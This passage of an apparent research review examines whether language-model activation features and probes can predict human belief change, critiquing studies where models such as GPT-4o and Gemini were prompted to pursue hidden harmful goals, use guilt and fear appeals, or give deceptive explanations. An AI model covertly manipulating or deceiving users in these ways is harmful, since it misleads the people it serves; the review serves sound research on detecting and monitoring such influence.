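| Shift on a three-question index, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Same shift in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median words in sentences naming UBI, per conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

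The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 1-point figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the figure is compatible with no effect. The covert effect on the more sensitive index was barely statistically significant.

Much of the gap arose because people rarely talked about anything that let the chatbot bring up UBI. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of the treated group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But low exposure doesn't explain the whole gap. The instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect by that increase gives 0.068 standard deviations for people who received an argument because of the instruction, still far below 0.36.

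Timing may explain some of the rest, since people in the open condition answered minutes after the conversation. Among those who had an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099. How people used the chatbot determined who was in this subgroup, so the comparison is only suggestive.

These results suggest that a feature would be hard to test on ordinary chatbot use. The UBI arguments changed beliefs by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on average, so even a feature that detected them perfectly would be only weakly related to belief. People in the treated group averaged about 65 conversations each, and only about two of those mentioned UBI, so a feature's average activity over the eight weeks would mostly reflect unrelated conversations about recipes, emails and homework. Researchers would have to find the few relevant sentences and measure the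 feature there. If they still found no relationship with belief, the feature might be useless, or the influence might be too small to detect.

An openly persuasive conversation is a better place to start because there is more change to predict. But a feature that works there may not work on a passing remark in a chat about something else. Neither condition isolates manipulation. The covert chatbot hid its purpose, which some definitions treat as manipulative, but its arguments could have been sound.

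### Guessing the purpose and dropping out

People may give the answers they think researchers want. A control group doesn't fully solve this, because people in the control conversation, which was about autumn in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, have no persuasive message to go along with. Participants in that experiment rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than the autumn one on whether the assistant was trying to persuade them, so some of the 21-point effect could be politeness.

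Evidence suggests that this problem is limited. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports that Mummolo and Peterson tested over 12,000 participants and found that telling them the hypothesis did not change the effects. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness is unlikely to explain effects that last for months. That is a good argument for the 1.9 points that remained, but a weaker one for the 11 points that did not.

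Records of behaviour can also help identify false reports. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, used official turnout records to identify the 28 per cent of participants who said they had voted but had not. The estimated effects on political views were nearly the same for these participants as for those who reported their turnout accurately.

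Dropout can bias a result even after random assignment. Suppose 80 of 100 treated people move 5 points towards the model's goal, and the other 20 find its guilt trips irritating and move 10 points away. The true average is +2. If the irritated people quit before the second rating, the measured average will be +5. This is a particular risk in studies of manipulation, since the people who leave may be the ones who noticed the manipulation.

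Velez and colleagues got final responses from 81 per cent of people in every group, which is reassuring because uneven dropout can bias the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues found uneven dropout in two of their experiments and calculated bounds for the effect. If 90 per cent of the treated group and 80 per cent of the control group respond, for example, researchers can calculate the effect once without the highest ninth of the treated ratings and once without the lowest ninth. The two results bracket the effect, assuming that treatment never makes anyone less likely to respond. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was positive at both bounds.

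### Consent, debriefing and low stakes

Researchers normally have to tell participants what they are agreeing to, but telling them about persuasion can change the result. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a general warning before the chat gives some protection against persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. Smith and colleagues labelled manipulative tactics during the conversation, which reduced the shift towards the model's hidden objective by 78 per cent.

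A consent form is a much milder warning than a running commentary, but it may still make people harder to persuade. Velez and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their study, where they told everyone that they might encounter persuasive information. The comparison between groups remained fair because everyone received the same warning. The alternative is to conceal the study's purpose and explain it in a debriefing.

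Debriefing can also repair some of the damage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used models to strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories and found that later corrections reversed the effect. But if researchers correct the false belief straight after the conversation, they can't measure how long it would have lasted, and if they wait for a follow-up, people remain misled in the meantime.

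Debriefing can't make serious harm acceptable, so researchers keep the stakes low, such as part of a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may be more or less persuasive when the stakes are higher. People might resist harder when they have more to lose, or fear or desperation might make them more vulnerable. A feature that predicts small donations could fail in either case.

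## Does text that looks manipulative change people's minds more?

The evidence so far suggests that text that looks manipulative often doesn't change people's minds more than other text. In one large experiment from 2026, scores for manipulative wording were almost unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. In another, a model that used manipulative cues more than three times as often was no more influential on most measures. Other studies found that deceptive explanations and hidden goals did influence people, but the text in those studies did not necessarily look manipulative.

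This matters for features because a feature may do little more than register wording. If a feature is related to belief change only through the cues in the text, and the relationships are linear, then

correlation(feature, belief change) = correlation(feature, cues) × correlation(cues, belief change)

Suppose the feature has a correlation of 0.9 with cues, but cues have a correlation of only 0.1 with belief change. The feature's correlation with belief change will be 0.09. Even a feature that tracked cues perfectly would reach only 0.1, the same as a perfect count of the cues. Real counts are imperfect, so a feature could predict belief change better than a count does just by detecting cues more accurately. To do much better than 0.1, it would have to detect something else, such as the quality of an argument or the pursuit of a hidden goal.

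### Hidden goals in everyday advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen and colleagues describe the PUPPET dataset, for which 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Each participant chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then talked with the model for 5 to 10 turns and rated the statement again. At the end, the researchers told them about any hidden goal the model had been pursuing.

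The researchers divided participants into six groups. In two groups, the model had a harmful hidden goal, such as getting the person to spend money, share private details or depend on the chatbot emotionally. In another two, it had a prosocial hidden goal, such as pointing out cheaper options or encouraging the person to seek support offline. In the last two, it had no hidden goal. In one group of each pair, the model could use a profile of the participant, including their personality and values.

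| Average change in rating | With profile | Without profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden goal | 10.38 | 9.70 |
| Prosocial hidden goal | −0.36 | −2.77 |
| No hidden goal | −0.50 | 3.45 |

The harmful goals had a clear effect, and giving the model a profile made no significant difference to its influence.

The result for the prosocial goals is less clear. Shen and colleagues describe positive changes as movement towards the model's goal, so the negative figures would mean that the model moved people slightly away from its goal. But they also report an average of 5.83 for the four hidden-goal groups combined, while the four figures in the table average only about 4.2. Reversing the sign of the two prosocial figures gives 5.8. The table therefore seems to show the raw change in people's ratings of statements that mostly favoured the harmful goal. If so, the prosocial model moved people in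 the intended direction. Compared with the groups that had no hidden goal, harmful goals moved people about 8.6 points and prosocial goals about 3.0. Harmful goals would still have had the larger effect, but by a smaller margin than the paper suggests.

Belief change varied far more between individuals than between these averages. The standard deviation was about 22 points whether or not the model had a hidden goal, so most of the variation between people came from something other than the hidden goal. Any manipulation score, including a feature's activity, would have to predict belief change despite that variation.

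### Scores for manipulative wording

Shen and colleagues tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation could predict the size of these changes. They had GPT-4o score all 1,035 conversations using prompts from earlier research, then compared each score with the absolute belief change. The prompts included one from AI-LieDar, which is about lying, one from CLAIM, which is about manipulation in courtrooms, and one from MentalManip, a dataset of film dialogue. Others came from PersuSafety, a benchmark for unethical persuasion.

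| Score | Correlation with absolute belief change |
|---|---|
| PersuSafety: overall persuasiveness (1 to 5) | 0.137 |
| PersuSafety: any persuasion strategy on its list | −0.023 |
| Ethics: truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Ethics: authenticity | −0.049 |
| Ethics: fairness | 0.018 |
| Ethics: average of the three | −0.021 |
| AI-LieDar | 0.007 |
| CLAIM | 0.039 |
| MentalManip | −0.022 |

Only the rating of overall persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation (Spearman's rho = 0.137, or about 2 per cent of the variation in ranks). None of the scores aimed specifically at lying or manipulation did. The persuasiveness rating covers persuasion in general, so it may reflect good arguments as much as manipulative ones.

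GPT-4o produced every score by answering a prompt, and the researchers did not test any activation probe. The paper is inconsistent about where the successful rating came from. Its table lists it under PersuSafety, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, while the text attributes it to Jaipersaud and colleagues, who used probes to study persuasion. A reader who saw only the text might wrongly conclude that a probe had predicted human belief change.

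With this many conversations, the margin of error on each correlation is about ±0.06, so the results rule out a strong relationship between these scores and absolute change. But absolute change is a poor test of whether a detector can identify influence. If changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 22 points, moving everyone 10 points in the same direction raises the average absolute change only from about 17.6 to 19.3. The rise is small because some people who would have moved the other way now move less.

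Based on the group averages above, a perfect detector that flagged every conversation with a harmful hidden goal and no others would have a correlation of roughly 0.21 with the signed change in ratings, but only about 0.06 with the absolute change. Judged by absolute change, it would look almost as useless as the scores in the table. A fairer test would use signed belief change for every score. The paper gives this correlation only for the persuasiveness rating, where it is 0.095, lower than the correlation with absolute change.

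Shen and colleagues conclude that detecting manipulation in text differs from predicting how much a person's belief will change. That seems right, and a detector can be good at identifying manipulative text without helping to predict belief change. Their table is weaker evidence about whether manipulative wording contributes to influence.

### Forecasting belief change directly

The researchers also asked language models to forecast each participant's later rating. The models received the conversation, the statement and the earlier rating, and in one version also the participant's profile. The predicted change was the forecast minus the earlier rating.

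| Model | Correlation with actual change (without / with profile) | Average predicted change (without / with profile) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 / 0.453 | 2.0 / 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 / 0.410 | 5.5 / 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 / 0.430 | 6.1 / 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 / 0.424 | 3.2 / 2.1 |

These correlations, from about 0.38 to 0.46, are much higher than those for the manipulation scores. The profile improved the correlation noticeably only for DeepSeek.

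Beliefs shifted by an average of 3.3 points. GPT-4o predicted a smaller shift, Gemini and Llama predicted larger ones, and DeepSeek was almost exactly right without the profile but too low with it. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says the models systematically underestimated the size of belief shifts.

Even the best forecasts were far from precise. GPT-4o's root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that weights large misses more heavily, was 20.0 points without the profile. Predicting the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22, and Llama's forecasts were hardly better, at 21.9. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones might do better.

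The correlations are also hard to interpret, because the predicted and actual changes both subtract the same number:

predicted change = forecast − earlier rating

actual change = later rating − earlier rating

If someone's earlier rating happens to be unusually high, both changes will tend to be low. This can create a correlation between them even if the forecast contains no information about the conversation.

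Imagine a forecaster who never reads the conversation and simply moves every rating a tenth of the way towards 50. Someone who starts at 80 gets a forecast of 77, and someone who starts at 20 gets 23. Because of regression to the mean, these forecasts will often have the right sign. If the earlier and later ratings have equal spreads and a correlation of r, then the correlation between predicted and actual change is

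√((1 − r) / 2)

For r = 0.7, this is 0.39, slightly higher than DeepSeek's result without the profile. The forecaster predicts only small changes, but this doesn't matter because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Even random forecasts with the same spread as the ratings would have a correlation of about 0.27.

The true r in PUPPET could be different. If it were 0.9, the forecaster who ignores the conversation would score only 0.22, and the language models' results would look more impressive. If it were 0.5, that forecaster would score 0.5 and beat all the models. Shen and colleagues do not report how well the earlier rating alone predicts the change, so we can't tell from their results how much the models learned from the conversations.

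Researchers can test a forecast by substituting it for the treatment group in the equation that adjusts for the earlier rating, then checking whether it improves predictions for people whose data they did not use to fit the equation. They could test a feature's activity the same way.

### More manipulative cues, similar results

PUPPET gave the model a goal but did not vary how often it used manipulative cues. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to doing that in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants gave an initial rating and then either had a one-sided conversation with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards that also favoured one side.

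The model had a covert goal in every conversation. For some participants, its prompt included instructions to use specific manipulative cues to pursue it. For others, the prompt did not mention using such cues and included instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive the person. The paper calls these conditions explicit and non-explicit steering, but both are forms of prompting.

A language model acting as a judge checked the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of responses when the prompt asked for manipulation, and in 8.8 per cent when the model had only the covert goal. (With simulated users, the rates were 64.5 and 22.3 per cent.)

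This large difference in cues had little visible effect on the people in the policy experiments:

| Public policy | Prompted to manipulate | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

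A belief counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on the favoured side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. It counted as flipped if someone on the other side crossed the midpoint. Both versions of the model beat the cards on every measure except donations, where the differences were not statistically significant. The two versions did not differ significantly on any measure.

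These percentages are fairly precise, but manipulation could still have a modest benefit. The gap in flipped beliefs was about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true gap could be as large as 9 points.

The pattern was less uniform in the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues compared the two prompts on 12 outcomes across all three subjects and found a significant difference in three outcomes, with the model prompted to manipulate more effective each time. It strengthened beliefs about investments in 49 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent for the model with only a covert goal. It strengthened beliefs about health supplements in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent, and flipped them in 55 per cent, compared with 41 per cent.

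So an instruction to manipulate can increase a model's influence. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the judge's accuracy, so it isn't clear how much the two versions differed in their use of cues on other subjects. Also, only one of the prompts prohibited deceiving people or inventing facts, so the advantage in health might have come from false claims about supplements rather than from appeals to guilt or fear.

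In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked another group ("othering and maligning") or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. A single count of all the cues could therefore miss real relationships, because some cues go with more belief change and others with less. No cue correlated significantly with what people did.

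We can't conclude that appeals to fear backfire, because the researchers did not assign individual cues at random. A model may use fear appeals more often when a person is already resisting its arguments. Suppose it talks to 100 stubborn people and 100 open-minded ones, and uses a fear appeal with 60 of the stubborn people and 20 of the open-minded ones. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the stubborn people and 50 per cent of the open-minded ones change their minds whatever it says. Then 16 of the 80 people who received a fear appeal would change their minds, or 20 per cent, compared with 44 of the 120 who didn't, or about 37 per cent. Fear appeals would seem to reduce persuasion even though they had no effect. A feature that was active during fear appeals would show the same misleading pattern.

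The cues were also difficult to measure. The judge was right on 95 per cent of the examples that experts had labelled as clear cases, but it agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a harder set, made up of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. When experts looked at a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and their agreement with the lay raters was no better than chance (−0.046). Labelling errors usually weaken correlations, so poor measurement may explain some of the apparent gap between cues and influence. A feature that detected cues more reliably than the judge does might also predict influence better.

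Influence also varied a lot by topic and country. Compared with the cards, the model was most effective in the investment task and least effective in the health task, where the cards worked unusually well. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Researchers who found a solid relationship between a cue and belief change among British participants discussing policy would need to test it again before relying on it for other topics or countries.

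### Deception that does not show in the wording

Some experiments did find that deceptive text was more influential. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied 589 people in the US. Participants rated the truth of statements from 1 to 5, received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw GPT-3 explanations that were honest for some statements and deceptive for others.

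Deceptive explanations changed ratings of true news headlines by 0.40 points more than honest explanations did, and ratings of false headlines by 0.29 points more. Adding a deceptive explanation to a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.32 points more than the verdict alone did, and lowered belief in true headlines by 0.72 points more.

Danry and colleagues did not preregister the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations, and it uses absolute change, which depends on how much room people have to move. Someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can go up by only 1 point after an honest explanation but down by 3 after a deceptive one. If most first ratings were on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations would have an advantage unrelated to how they were written. Comparing deceptive explanations with the verdict alone avoids this problem, since both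 groups received the same wrong answer. That comparison shows that a deceptive explanation adds influence, but not that it adds more than an honest one would.

Even if the result is entirely correct, it doesn't mean that text that looks manipulative is more persuasive. The researchers found no significant differences between the two kinds of explanation in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, though with only 56 explanations for the headlines, they could have missed small differences. The main difference was that one kind argued for something false, and a detector for guilt trips and false deadlines would probably have flagged neither.

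Readers were less likely to believe a false headline when the deceptive explanation supporting it was logically invalid, meaning that its conclusion would not have followed even if the explanation had been true. Validity made no significant difference for explanations used to discredit true headlines. So the more influential deceptive explanations were sometimes the logically valid ones, which might also have looked the most like honest reasoning.

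If a model's activations contain information about whether the text it is writing is false, a feature that captures this information could predict which explanations will mislead people better than a wording detector can. Researchers would still need to test the feature against people's ratings, because a false explanation can also be unconvincing.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had people discuss financial and emotional decisions with an AI. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, people shifted towards harmful options when the AI had a hidden manipulative objective, and adding explicit psychological strategies made it only slightly more effective. The Google DeepMind results for public policy were similar, in that telling a model with a covert goal which cues to use made little difference.

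A model with a covert goal can influence someone by choosing which facts to include. It might describe the benefits of an investment accurately and leave out the fees. Each sentence would pass a check for manipulative cues, but the person might still end up with a badly distorted view. To recognise this, a detector would need to know what the model had omitted or what it was trying to achieve.

### Facts and arguing for a side

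If manipulative cues don't explain most of a model's influence, the information it provides might. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a set of large experiments in which persuasion depended mainly on how rich in facts the model's responses were. In their summary of the study, Akbulut and colleagues note that personalisation and model size mattered less.

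This could help explain why adding manipulative cues often makes little difference. A reply has limited space, and a paragraph about how guilty the person should feel may replace a paragraph of evidence. The cue could then have some influence without making the whole reply more persuasive. To separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the lost evidence, researchers would need to vary the cues while keeping the number of factual claims the same.

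A response dense with facts can still be dishonest, because its claims may be false, or true but carefully selected. A high density of facts therefore doesn't show that the persuasion was rational. Researchers should still measure it when they test a manipulation feature, in case the feature is tracking the density of facts rather than manipulation.

Another candidate is whether the model argues for a side at all. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured which political positions 43 models tended to express. They then chose the most conservative and most liberal models on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, police and taxes. In an experiment, 1,523 Americans considered one proposal on each topic. For each proposal, they either talked with a model for three minutes or had no conversation, and then chose to support or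 oppose it.

Aldahoul and colleagues compared the stances of people who had talked to conservative-leaning models with those of people who had talked to liberal-leaning ones. In some conversations, a prompt told the model to argue for its side. In others, the same models were free to respond naturally and were told only to stay on topic. The gap between the two groups' stances was 10.6 percentage points wider when the prompt told the models to argue. Without that instruction, there was no detectable gap in the expected direction (−0.2 points), and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be meaningful.

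In the prompt that worked, the researchers asked the model to argue a position but did not ask for deception or emotional pressure. They did not measure manipulative cues, so some may have appeared anyway, but honest advocacy could account for the whole effect.

The choice of conversations therefore matters when testing a feature. In the conversations without an instruction to argue, even a feature that accurately tracked the model's political leaning would have had almost no influence to predict. If researchers pooled both kinds of conversation, any feature that was more active when the model argued for a side could seem to predict persuasion, even if it had nothing to do with manipulation.

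## Can activations be matched with what people later believed or did?

Researchers can match activations with human outcomes if they have the text of each conversation and a record of what the person later believed or did. No published study appears to have matched a manipulation feature's activations with measured changes in belief. The closest work tested a persuasion probe against people's decisions to donate to charity, but the probe probably worked mainly by detecting that people had already agreed to give.

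### The matching design, step by step

1. Keep the full text of every conversation, each person's belief before and after it, the topic, and the condition to which the researchers assigned the person.
2. Run the text through a language model and save the activations. The model processes the conversation without writing anything new.
3. Measure the feature at every token, for example as a projection onto a probe direction or as the strength of an SAE feature.
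4. Pool the token readings into one number per conversation.
5. Estimate how well that number predicts the later belief when the earlier belief, the topic and the condition are also in the equation.

A reader model computes activations on a conversation written by another model or a person. Researchers don't need one if they can run the original model, because replaying the text with the same hidden instructions reproduces almost exactly the activations the model had at the time. Without those instructions, the activations will differ. The PUPPET conversations might suit this design, but researchers would have to use a reader model because GPT-4o wrote the advice in them and outsiders can't inspect its activations.

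A reader model may be good enough to predict people's reactions, because the people also saw only the text. But a successful test would validate a feature only in the reader model. A developer who wanted to monitor GPT-4o would have to find a similar feature in that model and repeat the test.

How activations are pooled across tokens can change the result. Suppose a model writes four messages of 50 tokens each. A "false urgency" feature activates at 4 on ten tokens about a false deadline in the second message, and at 0.1 everywhere else. The mean is about 0.3, the maximum is 4, and the mean for the last message is 0.1. If the model then wrote another 200 harmless tokens, the overall mean would fall to about 0.2, although the person would have read the same false deadline.

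Mean activation across a conversation suits influence that builds up gradually. Maximum activation suits a single decisive sentence, but it can be higher just because a conversation is longer. Activation on the last message is closest in time to the later rating, but it is also the most affected by what the person has already said.

The regression extends the equation that adjusts for the earlier rating:

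Y = a + bX + cG + mF + u + e

Y is the later rating, X is the earlier one, G is the group (1 for the persuasive condition, 0 for the control), and a, b and c mean the same as before. The new terms are F, the pooled feature reading; m, its weight; u, an adjustment for the topic; and e, the part of the later rating that the equation doesn't predict. Where the model argued against the statement, researchers reverse both rating scales so that a higher rating is always closer to the model's goal. For a yes-or-no choice such as a donation, researchers would use a similar equation for the probability of saying yes.

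The relevant weight is m. Suppose F is measured in standard deviations and m is 3. If two people had the same earlier rating, topic and condition, the one whose conversation scored one standard deviation higher on the feature would end up, on average, 3 points closer to the model's goal.

With G in the equation, m describes differences between conversations in the same condition. If the feature was active whenever the model had a hidden goal and inactive otherwise, F and G would carry the same information and researchers couldn't estimate m. Such a feature might still be a useful detector of hidden goals, so fitting the equation without G is also worthwhile. But a feature that predicts belief only when G is left out may only indicate which condition each person was in, which the researchers already knew.

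### Testing on new people and topics

An equation usually fits the data used to estimate it better than it fits new data. Researchers should therefore estimate the weights on some of the people and then predict the later ratings of the others, once with F and once without it. Suppose the average squared error of these predictions is 400 without F and 392 with it. F then accounts for 2 per cent of the variation that the other variables left unexplained, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14.

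Leaving out whole topics is a harder test. A supposed pressure feature might respond to financial vocabulary, and people might happen to be most persuadable in the conversations that use it most. The feature would then predict belief change for new people discussing investments, but probably not for people discussing vaccines or housing policy. A new topic has no estimate of u, so researchers would use the average u of the topics they already have.

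Researchers also need to choose the layer, feature and pooling method without looking at data from the people reserved for the test. Otherwise, one of the many possible combinations is likely to seem predictive by chance.

### Persuasion probes and charity donations

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on layer 26 activations from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. They used synthetic dialogues, about 100 per class, in which one simulated speaker tried to persuade another. One probe classified the persuasion as successful or unsuccessful. Others estimated the personality of the speaker being persuaded and whether the persuader used logic, emotion or credibility.

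The test of the persuasion probe used PersuasionforGood, a dataset of conversations in which one person asks another to donate part of their payment for the study to Save the Children. A conversation counted as persuasive if the second person decided to donate. The test set had 232 persuasive conversations and 169 unpersuasive ones.

The measure of accuracy was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose two donors score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-donors score 0.6 and 0.2. The donor scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a donor and a non-donor, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

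Jaipersaud and colleagues plot the AUROC for donations after each turn of the conversation, counting every message as a turn, but do not give the values in the text. The AUROC was low during the first seven turns, peaked at turns 8, 10 and 12, and was low again towards the end of the conversations, which averaged about 20 turns. On DailyPersuasion, a dataset of dialogues between GPT-powered agents, the AUROC was perfect at the second-last turn, but those dialogues involve no human decision.

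The donation result connects a reader model's activations with a real choice, which is rare and valuable. But people wrote both sides of the original conversations, so it provides little evidence about influence by a language model. The test also had no control group and didn't adjust for how willing each person already was to donate. In one published transcript, the person asks how to help before the persuader has named the charity, and a donation by someone like that counts as successful persuasion.

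Another problem is that some of the failures were synthetic. The original data contained mostly successes, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write additional conversations in which the persuader fails. Their table of sample sizes does not separate these from the human conversations. Suppose 100 of the 169 failures were synthetic, and the probe gave all of them lower scores than any donor but could only guess on the real ones. The AUROC would be

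(100 × 1 + 69 × 0.5) / 169 ≈ 0.80

This result would look respectable even though the probe couldn't distinguish real donors from real non-donors. The actual share of synthetic failures may be smaller, but the risk is realistic because the probe had learned from model-written refusals. A fair test would report the AUROC for human conversations alone.

The labels for persuasion strategy were weak too. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on them with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would agree 40 per cent of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.33 means they agreed about 60 per cent of the time.

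Because of this, Jaipersaud and colleagues compared the strategy probe's output with labels from another model, GPT-4.1-Nano, instead of human labels. Averaged across all conversations at each turn, the probe's mix of strategies was closer to GPT-4.1-Nano's than the mix from prompting Llama was. But two methods can have identical averages and still disagree about individual conversations, for example if one labels conversation A emotional and conversation B logical, and the other does the reverse. So there is little evidence that the probe correctly identified the strategy in a particular conversation.

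### When the probe has already seen the answer

Outcome leakage happens when a predictor has access to the outcome it is supposed to predict. A probe that processes the whole conversation may detect that the person has already agreed, in which case a high AUROC wouldn't show that the probe had found anything persuasive.

The transcripts published by Jaipersaud and colleagues contain plenty of leakage, where people reveal whether they intend to donate. One donor writes "sure would love to" at turn 14 and names an amount at turn 16. A non-donor writes "I just can't see doing that" at turn 16, and the persuasion probability drops sharply. It rises again at turns 19 and 20, when the two people exchange friendly goodbyes. Jaipersaud and colleagues note that the AUROC peaks around the point where people typically express their intentions about donating.

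The training method made this likely. The sample prompts for the synthetic dialogues include instructions for the simulated listener to accept clearly, or to start expressing a decision, at a particular point. The main probe was trained on entire conversations, so it could easily separate the two classes by recognising acceptance and refusal.

Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers deleted single words from refusals, removing "No" or "Not" strongly affected the persuasion probability. When they applied the probe to individual replies in PersuasionforGood, it classified replies that agreed to donate as persuasive more often than replies that declined. They present this as evidence that the probe is well calibrated, which is reasonable if the probe is meant to find the moment when someone agrees, but it is a reason for caution about using the probe to predict influence.

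The main probe's accuracy on DailyPersuasion stayed at 95 per cent when the last turn was omitted to address this problem. But in one of the sample dialogues, the listener agrees at turn 10 and the persuader replies at turn 11, so removing the last turn would leave the agreement in place.

Their personality probes gave the most interesting early signal. The researchers flagged a conversation as a likely failure if the person's agreeableness score was below 0.2 or their neuroticism score above 0.8. At turns 3 to 5, before most people had stated a decision, this rule caught a large fraction of the failures with few false alarms. However, they chose these thresholds after looking at examples from the same dataset, and in at least one failed conversation the person had already declined at turn 4.

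The remedy is to measure the feature only on the model's messages, before the person responds to them. The simplest version uses the model's first persuasive message. In models like Llama, the activation at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the person's later replies can't affect a measurement taken on the first message.

The model's later messages react to what the person has said, so selecting only the model's tokens from the whole conversation doesn't keep the person's responses out of the data. If someone agrees at turn 10 and the model writes "Thank you so much" at turn 11, the activations at turn 11 contain information about the agreement. Hiding the person's replies from the reader model doesn't remove that information, because the thank-you still suggests that the person agreed.

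Researchers could instead use only the activations up to a fixed early turn in every conversation, before the model asks for a decision. PersuasionforGood wouldn't suit this well, because persuaders first asked for a donation at very different points (turn 3 in one transcript and turn 17 in another). In a new experiment, researchers could set the timing of the request in advance. The analysis would miss any influence after the cut-off, but it would test whether activations predict a decision the model hasn't yet asked for.

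### A baseline that uses only the text

Even without leakage, a feature may predict belief change only because it tracks something obvious, such as message length. Researchers should compare its predictions with those of a baseline that uses the same text up to the same cut-off. A simple baseline would use counts of words, factual claims and manipulative cues. A stronger one would use a language model to forecast the later rating.

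Suppose the typical prediction error for new people is 18.0 points using the earlier rating, topic and condition, and 17.6 points after adding the text baseline. If the error stays at 17.6 when the feature is also added, the feature provides no predictive information beyond the baseline, even if it predicted well on its own. If the error falls to 17.3, the feature provides information that the baseline doesn't.

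A reader model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the conversation than the text does, but they may make that information easier to use. For example, a probe might detect a subtle contradiction that a word count or a weak forecasting model would miss. A better forecasting model could find the same contradiction from the text alone.

In the donation test, prompting Llama to classify the conversations gave peaks at roughly the same turns as the probe. Jaipersaud and colleagues argue for probes partly because they are fast, since a probe takes very little compute once the activations exist. Speed is a good reason to use a probe to monitor thousands of conversations, even if it is no more accurate than prompting, but it doesn't show that the feature captures anything about influence beyond what is visible in the text.

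### Assigning texts at random

The matching design finds associations, and high-activation conversations may differ from the rest in many other ways. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use a model's internal representation to address part of this problem. In their main example, they study how a military background affected voters' ratings of political candidates. The data come from an experiment by Fong and Grimmer, in which 1,886 voters rated candidate biographies from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

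Random assignment makes the readers of different biographies similar on average, but biographies that mention military service may still differ from the others in length or in the candidate's education.

The same problem would arise with manipulative cues. Suppose messages with few facts move people by 4 points, messages with many facts move them by 10, and an appeal to guilt adds 2 points to either kind. If 80 per cent of the guilt messages have few facts, compared with 20 per cent of the other messages, the averages will be

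guilt: 2 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.2

no guilt: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8

Guilt would seem to reduce persuasion by 1.6 points when it actually adds 2. Comparing messages with the same number of facts would give the right answer, but researchers don't always know which differences between messages matter.

Imai and Nakamura use the model's activations to find them. In their method, an open model generates texts from randomly assigned prompts, or repeats existing texts exactly, and researchers save its internal representation of each text. For models like Llama, Imai and Nakamura suggest using the last token's activation, because it can draw on everything before it. The researchers also record whether each text contains the feature of interest, such as military service, and each reader's rating.

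A neural network then compresses the representation into a shorter summary that, together with the feature of interest, predicts the ratings. This summary is meant to capture the other properties of the text that affect readers. A second model estimates how likely a text with a given summary is to contain the feature. The final estimate combines both models, with researchers fitting them on one part of the data and applying them to another. Its target is

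effect = average of [Y(1, U) − Y(0, U)]

where Y(1, U) is a reader's rating of a text with the feature, Y(0, U) is the rating of a text without it, and U stands for all the other properties that affect the rating, which stay the same.

The summary has to leave something out. If it captured everything in the text, it would also capture whether the text mentions military service, so there would be no texts to compare that match on the summary but differ on that feature.

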